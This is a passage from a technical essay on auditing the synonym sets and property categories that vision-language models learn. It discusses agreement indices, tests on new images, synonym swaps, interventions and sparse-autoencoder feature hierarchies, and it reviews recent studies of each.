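Here "both" is the number of pairs that both runs group together, and "average" is the mean of the number of pairs that each run groups together. "Expected" is the product of the two runs' pair counts divided by the total number of pairs. The index is 1 for identical groups and about 0 for groups that agree no more than chance predicts. The run without any synonyms would score 0.

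Suppose three runs group six words as follows:

| Run | Synonym sets | Pairs put together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cube, block; ball, sphere; small, tiny | 3 |
| 2 | cube, block; ball; sphere; small, tiny | 2 |
| 3 | cube, ball; block, sphere; small, tiny | 3 |

Six words form 15 pairs. Run 1 groups three of these pairs, run 2 groups two, and run 3 groups three. Runs 1 and 2 share two pairs. The number expected by chance is 3 × 2 / 15 = 0.4 and the average number of pairs per run is 2.5, so the index is (2 − 0.4) / (2.5 − 0.4) = 0.76. Runs 1 and 3 share only the pair "small" and "tiny". The expected number is 0.6 and the average is 3, so the index is (1 − 0.6) / (3 − 0.6) = 0.17. Simple agreement would be 93% for the first comparison and 73% for the second, which greatly overstates how well run 3 matches run 1.

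The index requires groups that don't overlap, so it works for synonym sets but not always for super concepts. For super concepts, the auditor can compare the lists of exclusive pairs and report the share that appears in every run.

High agreement between runs suggests that the method is reliable, but the agreement could come from the data rather than the model, because every run uses the same images and questions. The auditor should therefore also repeat the clustering several times on each trained model, with a new classifier and a new sample of images each time. If the groups stay the same for one model but differ between models, the differences must come from the models. If the groups vary just as much for a single model, the differences between models are mostly noise.

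Five models with five clusterings each would be enough for a first estimate. Wang and colleagues report one set of groups, for CLEVR, while Han and colleagues averaged VCML's results over four runs.

### New images

A model may have memorised which objects in its training images go with which words, so the auditor should test the groups on images that weren't used for training. The procedure has to keep everything else fixed:

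1. Choose the cuts, train the classifier and form the groups using the training images.
2. Use the same cuts and classifier to fill a table for new images.
3. Recompute θ and count how many pairs change from synonymous or exclusive to something else.

An auditor who fits new cuts to the new images may hide a change in the scores. CLEVR's 15,000 validation images suit this test. Wang and colleagues used them to measure OCCAM's accuracy, but they say only that the table covers the dataset and don't report separate groups for new images.

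If new images come from another source, the auditor can first measure how much they differ from the old ones. Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a result that limits a concept classifier's error on the new images. This error is at most the error on the old images, plus half of a measure of the difference between the two sets, plus two terms that they treat as constant or negligible. To estimate the difference, they train another classifier to use the images' features to tell old from new. If it does so easily, the concept classifier may be much less accurate on the new images. The result assumes that the concepts mean the same in both sets.

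Testing on new images doesn't reveal every error. Schmalwasser and colleagues also distinguish between random and systematic mistakes in the labels used to train a concept classifier. Random mistakes can cancel out, but a classifier will learn systematic ones, such as labels that always put "sky" and "clouds" together. In a word-by-object table, these two words would then have nearly the same column on old and new images, so both sets of images would produce the same wrong group.

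### Swapping synonyms in questions

The table comes from single words that OCCAM processes outside any question. Swapping words in complete questions tests whether the groups predict how the model behaves in normal use. The auditor takes questions that contain "cube", replaces the word with "block", and counts how often the answer changes. If the two words form a synonym set, the answer should almost never change.

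A low count of changed answers is informative only if the word matters to the answer. The auditor should use questions that still contain "cube" in their effective form, and also test replacing "cube" with "sphere", making sure that "the sphere" refers to exactly one object in the scene. If 1% of answers change with "block" and 60% with "sphere", the model treats "cube" and "block" as synonyms and "cube" and "sphere" as different concepts. If only 2% change with "sphere", the questions are too easy to answer without the word.

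Counting changed answers is better than comparing accuracy. The model might get 50 questions right only with "cube" and another 50 right only with "block". Its accuracy would be the same with either word, even though 100 answers changed.

The auditor can repeat this for many pairs and check whether those with a higher θ lead to fewer changed answers. Pairs that break the pattern are worth examining. For example, "yellow" and "orange" might have a high θ on GQA even though swapping them changes many answers, which would suggest that the model makes a distinction that the table doesn't show.

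The test is easier to pass on CLEVR than on photographs. CLEVR's question program uses "cube" and "block" in the same templates, so training rewards a model for treating them alike. Hudson and Manning merged many synonyms before they generated GQA's questions, so one word of a pair may be rare or missing in the training data. A changed answer may then mean only that the model hasn't learned that word. Newer models have learned from far more text, and the next section covers how they handle such swaps.

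### Changing one concept and watching the answer

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a concept is to change the concept and see what happens to the model's answer. There are three places to make the change, and each tests something different.

The easiest part to edit is the list of concepts in the replacement test. The auditor changes a cube's entry from "red" to "blue", leaves everything else alone, and asks for the cube's colour and shape. The colour answer should change to "blue" and the shape answer should stay "cube". If the shape changes too, the retrained modules have linked it to colour. This test applies only to the version of OCCAM that reasons with concepts, so it gives no evidence about the original.

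Concepts can also be removed from the image. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for image classifiers, and is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' model of the same name. The method asks a language model to list the concepts in a photograph, finds the region that shows each one, and removes that region with a program that fills in the background. The fall in the classifier's confidence measures how much the concept mattered. For the classifier ResNet50, removing a concept lowered confidence by 47% on average, and removing the most important concept in each image lowered it by 94%.

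Editing can also leave traces that confuse the classifier. Russo and colleagues found little difference between the overall statistics of the original and edited images, and concluded that the traces didn't cause the fall. This comparison rules out a large general effect, but not damage to particular images. Some of their concepts, such as "macaw", also cover the whole object that the classifier has to name, so a large fall is expected. An auditor should remove other regions of the same size as a comparison.

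Removing a region works for objects but not for most properties, because a cube has to have some colour. For properties, the auditor can reuse the pairs of CLEVR scenes that differ only in one object's colour and compare the model's answers instead of its table entries. This tests how the model responds to the image but doesn't show how it represents colour internally.

The third place to look is the model's own features. Wang and colleagues give one example suggesting that OCCAM's features for different properties can be added and subtracted. They took the features of a large matte brown sphere, subtracted those of a small metal brown sphere, and added those of a small metal purple cylinder. The result moved closer to the features of a large matte purple cylinder. One example could be lucky, so an auditor should repeat this with thousands of sets of four objects and check whether the closest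 real object has the expected properties each time. A match would happen by chance about once in 96 times.

If the pattern holds, the auditor can use it to change a property inside the original model. Subtracting the average features of blue objects from those of red objects gives a direction from blue to red. Adding this difference to the features of a blue cube should change the model's answer about the cube's colour but not about its shape. A change of the same size in a random direction should change neither answer. If it has the same effect as the first change, the colour answer is sensitive to any disturbance of the features.

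The same method can test whether mutual exclusion comes from the model or only from the images. CLEVR has no objects that are both red and blue, so the images alone could produce the pair's score of 0. The auditor can add the features typical of red objects to a blue cube while keeping those typical of blue ones, then check the model's raw attention scores for both words. If the score for "blue" falls as the score for "red" rises, the two concepts compete within the model. If both scores stay high, the model can treat an object as red and blue at once, and the exclusion in the table came from the images. The altered features may be unlike anything in the training data, so the auditor should start with small changes and check that the model's answers about shape and size remain correct.

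## Applying the procedure to present vision-language models

OCCAM has one list of features per object and one unit that compares each object with a word, but present vision-language models have neither. An image encoder cuts the picture into patches and computes a list of numbers for each. A small network converts these lists into a form the language model can use, and the language model then processes patches and words together over dozens of layers. When Grandien and colleagues studied Gemma-4 E2B, a small open model with 35 layers, every image took up 280 positions with 1,536 numbers each. A cube may cover several of those positions, and no layer computes a single score for how well "red" fits it.

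Wang and colleagues expected this to be a problem. In their comparison on GQA, the transformer LXMERT scored 50.0% without pretraining and 60.0% after pretraining on larger collections of images and text, while OCCAM scored 56.2%. They wrote that pretraining improves accuracy but makes it difficult to induce concepts. They did not test this, and it applies mainly to reading verdicts from attention. The later steps only need a table of ones and zeros, which can come from any source of yes/no verdicts:

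| Step | OCCAM | Present model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the words | Nouns and adjectives from the training questions | A list that the auditor draws up |
| Scoring an object for a word | Raw attention score | Answer to a question about a marked object, or activity of an internal feature |
| Setting the cut | Boundary between two curves | The model's yes or no, or two curves fitted to its probabilities |
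| Filling gaps | Classifier | More questions |
| Scoring pairs and forming groups | Co-occurrence score θ | Unchanged |
| Replacement test | Retrain the reasoning module on concepts | Retrain a language model on internal features, which costs far more |

### Asking about marked objects

The auditor can number the objects in a picture, draw a box around one of them and ask "Is the object in the box red?" To ask about a relation, the auditor refers to two objects by number. The way an object is singled out can influence the answer. A red box is a bad choice for questions about colour, and cropping the picture to the object removes the other objects against which it is "small" or "large".

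If the developer provides the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", the auditor can compare those instead of using the written answer. A model biased toward "yes" will give it a high probability for every object, and setting a separate threshold for each word corrects for this.

The wording of the question matters more here than it did for OCCAM, where the auditor entered the bare word. If two phrasings of a question get different answers 10% of the time and their errors are independent, each has an error rate of about 5%. At that rate, two perfect synonyms that describe one object in eight would score only 1.39 on θ, so a cutoff of 1.5 would put them in separate groups. If the auditor asks each question in three phrasings and takes the majority answer, the score rises to 1.88. Real errors are probably not independent, so the improvement would be smaller, but the auditor should still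 measure this error rate before forming groups.

### Whether rewording changes the answer

Several studies have measured how stable current models' answers are when questions are reworded, but few isolate synonyms. *PSF-Med* (2026) asked medical vision-language models the same questions about scans in different words and counted how often the answer flipped. The rate varied elevenfold between models on the same benchmark, and general-purpose models had the problem too. Synonym replacement was one of several types of rewording, and some types flipped more answers than others. A larger model wasn't necessarily more stable. After further training of 0.1% of its parameters, MedGemma-4B was more accurate and more consistent than MedGemma-27B.

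The models in *PARC* (2025) were all sensitive to changes in the prompt, but they handled rewordings better than changes of meaning. When an antonym was used to negate a question, consistency fell almost to the level of random guessing. This is a problem for super concepts, because if a model's answers to "Is the door open?" and "Is the door closed?" contradict each other, the two columns will overlap, and the procedure will miss the exclusion even if the model sees the door correctly.

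Rewording can also change which object a system picks out. *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (2026) tested a pipeline in which a detector proposes objects and CLIP chooses the one that best matches a phrase. Given six similar phrases for each of 263 photographs, the pipeline chose an average of 2.11 different objects for each, and its choice varied in more than half of the photographs. Some of the phrases differed in meaning, so true synonyms would change the choice less often than this. The pipeline also used an early, fairly small version of CLIP.

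The clearest case of synonym replacement comes from *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026), which concerns models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. When a synonym replaced the name of a landmark in the instruction, the robot still went for the right object but completed the task less often. An audit of object choice alone would have grouped the two words as synonyms, while an audit of task success would have separated them. Both would be correct for the behaviour they measured, so the auditor has to decide which behaviour the synonym sets should describe.

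These rates also need a comparison with changes of meaning, like the swap of "cube" for "sphere" in the previous section. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes a pair of measures for models like CLIP, which give an image I and a caption c a matching score s(I, c). For a paraphrase c′, the invariance error is the average of

|s(I, c) − s(I, c′)|.

For a caption c† with the wrong object, colour or number, the positive rate is how often

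s(I, c) > s(I, c†).

A positive rate near 0.5 means the model can't tell the right caption from the wrong one, so a low invariance error would be worthless.

### Categories that come from the language model

Present vision-language models start with a language model that has already learned a great deal about categories from text. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) measured how much training on images changes this knowledge. They turned GQA's scenes into written descriptions and replaced a word in each yes/no question with a hypernym, such as "animal" for "dog". They also wrote four versions of each question that used an unrelated word instead. A model got credit only if it answered all five correctly. The dataset has 148,020 questions about 1,342 scenes.

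Qin and colleagues compared seven vision-language models with the language models they were built from. Six of the seven did better than their text-only counterparts on a test that contained no images. But when the researchers asked directly whether a cat is an animal or a vehicle, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. The pattern of similarities between concepts inside the models was also nearly the same, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 within each pair. Qin and colleagues conclude that visual training helps a model apply its knowledge of categories but leaves the knowledge itself mostly unchanged.

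That knowledge also carries over to images. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026), models whose image training left out the words for broader categories could still apply those words to pictures. This complicates an audit, because the groups from a word-by-object table may match ordinary English because the model has read a lot of it. To estimate the effect of that reading, the auditor can name an object without showing it and ask the same questions. If the answers for "lemon" are the same with and without the picture, the table contains little visual evidence, and the auditor should try a picture of a blue lemon.

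Models do less well when they have to place one object correctly at every level of a hierarchy. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) found low consistency in open models and traced much of it to their language models, which often failed the same test in text. GPT-4o was also inconsistent about images, but its language model was probably not the cause. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (Li, Zheng and Ling, 2026) reports that models can name a species correctly and still get a broader group wrong. After training aimed at this problem, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL beat the original 72-billion-parameter model by more than 10% on photographs of plants and animals.

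The tests differ in strictness, which may partly explain why these results seem to conflict with the good performance on direct questions in the study by Qin and colleagues. A model that gets each of six levels right 95% of the time, independently, gets all six right only 74% of the time. The subject may matter as well, since "animal" is a more familiar category than a family of beetles.

All of these studies concern hypernyms. They show whether a model classes dogs as animals, and the questions with unrelated words show whether it distinguishes cats from vehicles. None of the studies shows whether colours or materials form super concepts.

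### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The other route replaces the model's answers with its internal activity. A position in the model has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and most of them don't correspond to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder rewrites those numbers as a small selection from a large dictionary of features. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE++*, give the standard form. Let x be the list of d numbers at one position. An encoder converts it into a longer list f, with one entry per feature:

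f = σ(W₁(x − b))

Here W₁ is a matrix, b is a list of constants, and σ sets negative values to zero. A decoder then tries to recover the original numbers:

x̂ = W₂f + b

Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is. Training reduces

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |fⱼ|.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises activity, so most entries of f end up at zero. A common variant, called TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest entries. Grandien and colleagues used dictionaries of 6,144 features for lists of 768 numbers and kept 64 features active at a time, about 1% of the dictionary.

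The autoencoder is trained without specifying what its features should mean, so a person or a language model names each feature after looking at the images that activate it most. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) measured how similar the images for one feature are to each other. In one setting, the average similarity was 0.48 for the model's own numbers and 0.51 to 0.53 for the features, and making the dictionary up to 64 times larger hardly changed the features' average. The average improvement is small, but in the best cases a feature's images were almost identical in content.

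Matryoshka autoencoders also order their features. In a version that Grandien and colleagues tested, the first 96 features have to reconstruct the input by themselves, then the first 288, and so on up to all 6,144. The small sets have room only for broad concepts, and the later features add detail. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the idea to CLIP with nested levels of sparsity instead of nested sets of features.

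### From features to groups

The autoencoder's output can fill a table like the one for words, with a row for each image patch, a column for each feature and a one wherever the feature is active. The auditor can then compare columns as before:

- If two features are nearly always active together, they are near-duplicates, which correspond to synonyms.
- If one feature is active whenever another is, but not the reverse, they correspond to "animal" and "dog".
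- If several features are never active together, but each is active only when the same broader feature is, they may be the values of one property, like red and green under a general feature for colour.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found the last pattern in text. It used counts of how often features were active together to link them into trees, with each link pointing from the more common feature to the rarer one. In the resulting families, the children were active with their parent but rarely with each other. The features came from written documents, so the result doesn't show that colours in a vision model behave this way.

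The parallel with synonyms is weaker than it looks, because training discourages near-duplicates. If one feature already accounts for the part of x that a cube produces, activating a second one for the same purpose adds a penalty and improves nothing. The features also come from images, and an image of a cube looks the same whether someone calls it a cube or a block. According to *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (2025), most features in CLIP and three similar models respond mainly to images or mainly to text. The study's "Bridge Score" identifies pairs of image and text features that have similar directions and are active for matching pictures and captions. An auditor could use such pairs to look for synonyms. If the text features for "kid" and "child" connect to the same image features, the model uses the two words for the same things.

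Nearly all features are rare, so independent ones can look exclusive, just as rare words can. With 12 out of 8,192 features active per patch, the average feature has a base rate of 0.15%, and two independent features would score 0.003 on θ. Two independent features of average frequency would be expected to coincide three times in about 1.4 million patches. With about 8 million patches, a search through all 33.5 million pairs would be expected to give one false result. These estimates treat patches as independent, which neighbouring patches aren't, but a few million photographs provide hundreds of millions of patches. Chance is therefore a smaller problem than it is for rare words in GQA. However, most exclusions are real but uninteresting. A patch of turtle shell is never also a patch of car door, for example, so the requirement of a shared parent has to filter out most exclusive pairs.

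#### Features that are active in the same patches

The closest match to the word-by-object table is a system by Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*. They trained a Matryoshka autoencoder with 8,192 features on patches from CLIP, with about 12 active per patch. For each pair of features they calculated the probability that i is active given that j is, counting patches more heavily where j is stronger:

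C(i, j) = (sum of j's activity where both are active) / (sum of j's activity everywhere)

This is one half of θ in weighted form. If C(i, j) exceeds a threshold, i becomes a parent of j, as "turtle" is of "turtle shell". Wittenmayer and colleagues stress that this has to happen patch by patch. Over whole images, "field" and "cow" would often be active together and might become parent and child, although neither is a kind or part of the other. OCCAM's table avoids the same mistake by having one row per object.

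Five people rated each of about 1,000 features after seeing the images and regions that activated it most. They rated more than half as mostly or completely consistent, and most of the parent–child pairs as mostly or fully related. GPT-5.5 judged the direction of links only between features that were already consistent and related, and agreed with 79.79% of them. The study looked only for parents and children, but adding C(i, j) and C(j, i) would give a score for near-duplicates and mutually exclusive features from the same data.

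#### Several autoencoders on three encoders

Grandien and colleagues used the same kind of matrix to compare six types of autoencoder on CLIP, on the image model DINOv2 and on Gemma-4 E2B. They linked two features if the weighted probability was at least 0.9. A standard TopK autoencoder on CLIP produced a graph of about 2,120 features, a third of the dictionary, but children were seldom active when their parents were. Five of the six types produced graphs with mostly two levels, while a Matryoshka autoencoder with nested levels of sparsity produced five or six.

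Grandien and colleagues measure, among other things, the share of a parent's active cases in which at least one of its children is also active, which is close to coverage. A feature for colour whose children covered every case would be a good candidate for a super concept. But the researchers made no assumption about how the children relate to each other, so they didn't measure whether siblings exclude one another, though their data would allow it.

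The results also show that co-activity depends on the autoencoder as well as on the model. MP-SAE, one type of autoencoder, selects features one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left unexplained. On CLIP it produced no hierarchy because similar features were rarely active together, even though its reconstructions were the most accurate of the six. H-SAE, another type, has a built-in hierarchy. Its child features were reliably active with their parents, but they were no more specific than the parents, and the groups had little meaning. Even in the better cases, a strongly active child tended to occur with a more weakly active parent. When two features are never active together, an auditor therefore has to check whether the model or the autoencoder separates them.

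#### Features with similar directions

Zhao and colleagues worked with three complete vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-4B, Gemma-3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-13B. They trained a second autoencoder on the first autoencoder's feature directions, so that features with similar directions share a broader feature. For example, "truck" and "jeep" share one that the researchers call "vehicle".

The researchers scored each group by how similar the images for its members were. On ImageNet photographs with Qwen3-VL, their method averaged 0.78, against 0.70 for ordinary hierarchical clustering of the directions and 0.58 for a Matryoshka autoencoder. Part of this lead comes from training both autoencoders together, which lets the second reshape the features of the first. When the researchers restricted this influence, the score fell to 0.71 or 0.63, depending on the restriction. These lower scores are more relevant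 to an audit, because features that training has pushed into groups are weaker evidence of groups in the model.

The researchers also changed the groups' activity while the model described photographs. Adding activity for a whole group made the concept appear in 71.0% of descriptions, compared with 59.9% for the group's best single feature and 10.6% with no change. Removing a group's activity removed the concept from 40.1% of descriptions, compared with 34.1% for the best single feature and 12.4% for random features. So the groups influence what the model writes. The test covered ten concepts, and four language models judged the results.

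These groups are based on resemblance, but words with similar directions aren't necessarily mutually exclusive. "Truck" and "jeep" are alternatives, but "truck" and "wheel" could also have similar directions. Conversely, features of one concept can have almost unrelated directions, as in *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)*.

#### What the geometry might look like

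If models do store one choice per property, their features should have a recognisable shape. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) hypothesises that in DINOv2, each patch's list of numbers is a sum of contributions from a few "tiles", such as one for the kind of animal, one for position and one for depth. Each tile's contribution would be a weighted mix of typical cases, with weights that add up to one. A tile would then be much like a super concept with soft values. A patch could be 0.6 gray and 0.4 blue, but more of one would always mean less of the other. For language models, Qin and colleagues describe earlier work which found that, after a suitable transformation, hierarchies such as dog, canine and mammal appear as directions at right angles. That finding would need a separate test for images.

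### Reasons to doubt the features

Much of the evidence on how reliable sparse autoencoders are comes from text-only language models. It is still relevant because the method is the same, but the numbers may differ for images.

#### Dictionaries that change with the seed

If two autoencoders trained on the same model produce different features, groups of those features may be arbitrary too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B. Two autoencoders trained with different random seeds shared only 30% of their features. They conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a list of the features the model really uses.

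The stability of features between seeds depends heavily on sparsity. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about 64% of features were stable with 64 features active at a time, about 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. Its predictor, which needs only a single run, ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time. An auditor could use it to drop features that are likely to be unstable before grouping. Better training may also help. *Aligned Training* (2026) raised the agreement between seeds for Gemma 2 2B, and attributes the stability of a rival method to that method's runs starting from the same initial values.

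The best reply is that groups can be stable even when their members are not. If one run divides reds into "bright red" and "dark red" and another into "red cloth" and "red metal", the features differ but both runs have a group for red. Similarly, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that unstable features in text models still occupy the same part of the model's space from run to run.

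For images, Grandien and colleagues call their graphs stable because the size hardly changed over three seeds, with TopK graphs averaging 2,120 features and a standard deviation of 42. But two graphs of the same size can contain entirely different groups. A stricter check would sort the same objects for each seed by their most active feature in the colour group, then compare the sortings with the adjusted Rand index. The index compares how the objects are grouped, so it works even when no feature matches between runs.

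#### One concept, several features

When a dictionary grows, a feature for "red" may be replaced by separate features for red cars, red flowers and red cloth, which researchers call feature splitting. This is a particular problem here because the resulting features together look like a super concept. A patch of a red car activates one, a patch of a rose activates another, and they share the parent "red". The tests for exclusion and coverage would therefore classify "red car" and "red flower" as alternatives, in the same way as "red" and "green".

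No dictionary size avoids this. Wittenmayer and colleagues tried 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 features. Larger dictionaries classified photographs better, but their features pointed less consistently to the same kind of region. Matryoshka training helps somewhat because it keeps a broad feature alongside the fragments.

An auditor can tell fragments from values by changing one property in an image. If the auditor recolours a red car green, features that represent values of colour should switch from "red" to "green" while the other features stay the same. If the same red appears on a flower instead of a car, the model should switch from one fragment of "red" to another, even though the colour hasn't changed. The auditor can also form groups at several dictionary sizes and keep those that persist across sizes. Neither check is possible with the co-activity table alone.

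#### Untrained networks

Features can look meaningful even when the network has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights and found that several common quality measures didn't always distinguish these models from trained ones. This may be because the data already has structure that a random network preserves. That explanation seems even more likely for images. A red patch and a green patch have different pixel values before any processing, so a random encoder could easily produce separate features for them, and those features would form a colour category.

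In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) left the model unchanged and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 in a test that edited the model's behaviour, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. On artificial data with known features, three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7% to 9% of the features but accounted for about 71% of the variation. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

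In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, stability between seeds clearly separated a trained GPT-2 from a random one, while automatic descriptions of the random model's features still scored well. For a vision-language model, the comparison with an untrained model should include both an image encoder with random weights and an autoencoder with random directions. Finding a materials group only in the trained versions would be more interesting than finding a colour group, because no single pixel value distinguishes metal from rubber.

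#### Order that comes from the labels

Names can make a loose group look orderly. When a language model has to name a group that contains trucks, jeeps and a few unrelated patches, "vehicle" is a natural answer, and a reader of the list won't see the exceptions. The naming method of Wittenmayer and colleagues is particularly prone to this. To name a child, it adds the parents' directions to the child's own and picks the word with the closest CLIP embedding. They introduced this step because names for specific features were poor without it, but it also pulls the child's name towards the parent's, so the names will make the hierarchy look more sensible than the features alone would.

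Their other tests partly address this, because the judge that assessed the direction of the links saw images and highlighted regions. A stronger control would give the same labeller random groups of the same sizes to name. If people rate those groups nearly as highly as the real ones, the order comes from the labeller.

Language can also enter through the model's training. CLIP learned from captions, which is how Grandien and colleagues explain its "pool" group. DINOv2 learned from images alone, so it is a useful comparison. Its TopK graph had about 833 features, compared with 2,120 for CLIP, but the differences between types of autoencoder were similar in both models. Feature hierarchies therefore don't depend on captions, although some of CLIP's groups do.

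### How much of the audit exists

No published study seems to have run the full procedure on a model from 2025 or 2026, from a table of objects through synonym sets and super concepts to the checks against chance. Wittenmayer and colleagues name visual question answering with large vision-language models as future work. They did get as far as connecting their features to a small language model that writes captions. Its captions were about as good as with the original CLIP features, which is the nearest equivalent to a replacement test. The closest studies each cover part of the procedure:

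| Study | Models | What it provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenmayer and colleagues | CLIP | Co-activity of features, patch by patch | Exclusion, synonyms, answers to questions |
| Grandien and colleagues | CLIP, DINOv2, Gemma-4 E2B | Hierarchies, a measure like coverage, three seeds | Exclusion between siblings, links to words |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B, Gemma-3-4B, LLaVA-1.5-13B | Groups by direction, tests of their effect on output | Exclusion, synonyms |
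| Qin and colleagues | Seven vision-language models, tested in text | Category relations between words | Images, properties such as colour |

The behavioural route could fill these gaps with little effort. With CLEVR's 22 words, 1,000 objects and three phrasings of each question, an auditor would need 66,000 short answers. The auditor should render new scenes, because a current model may have trained on the published ones. The correct groups are known in advance, so any difference from them would suggest a problem with the model, the marking of objects or the questions, and the auditor could vary the last two. If the procedure failed to recover colour, shape, size and material from scenes this simple, the auditor would have little reason to trust its groups for photographs.
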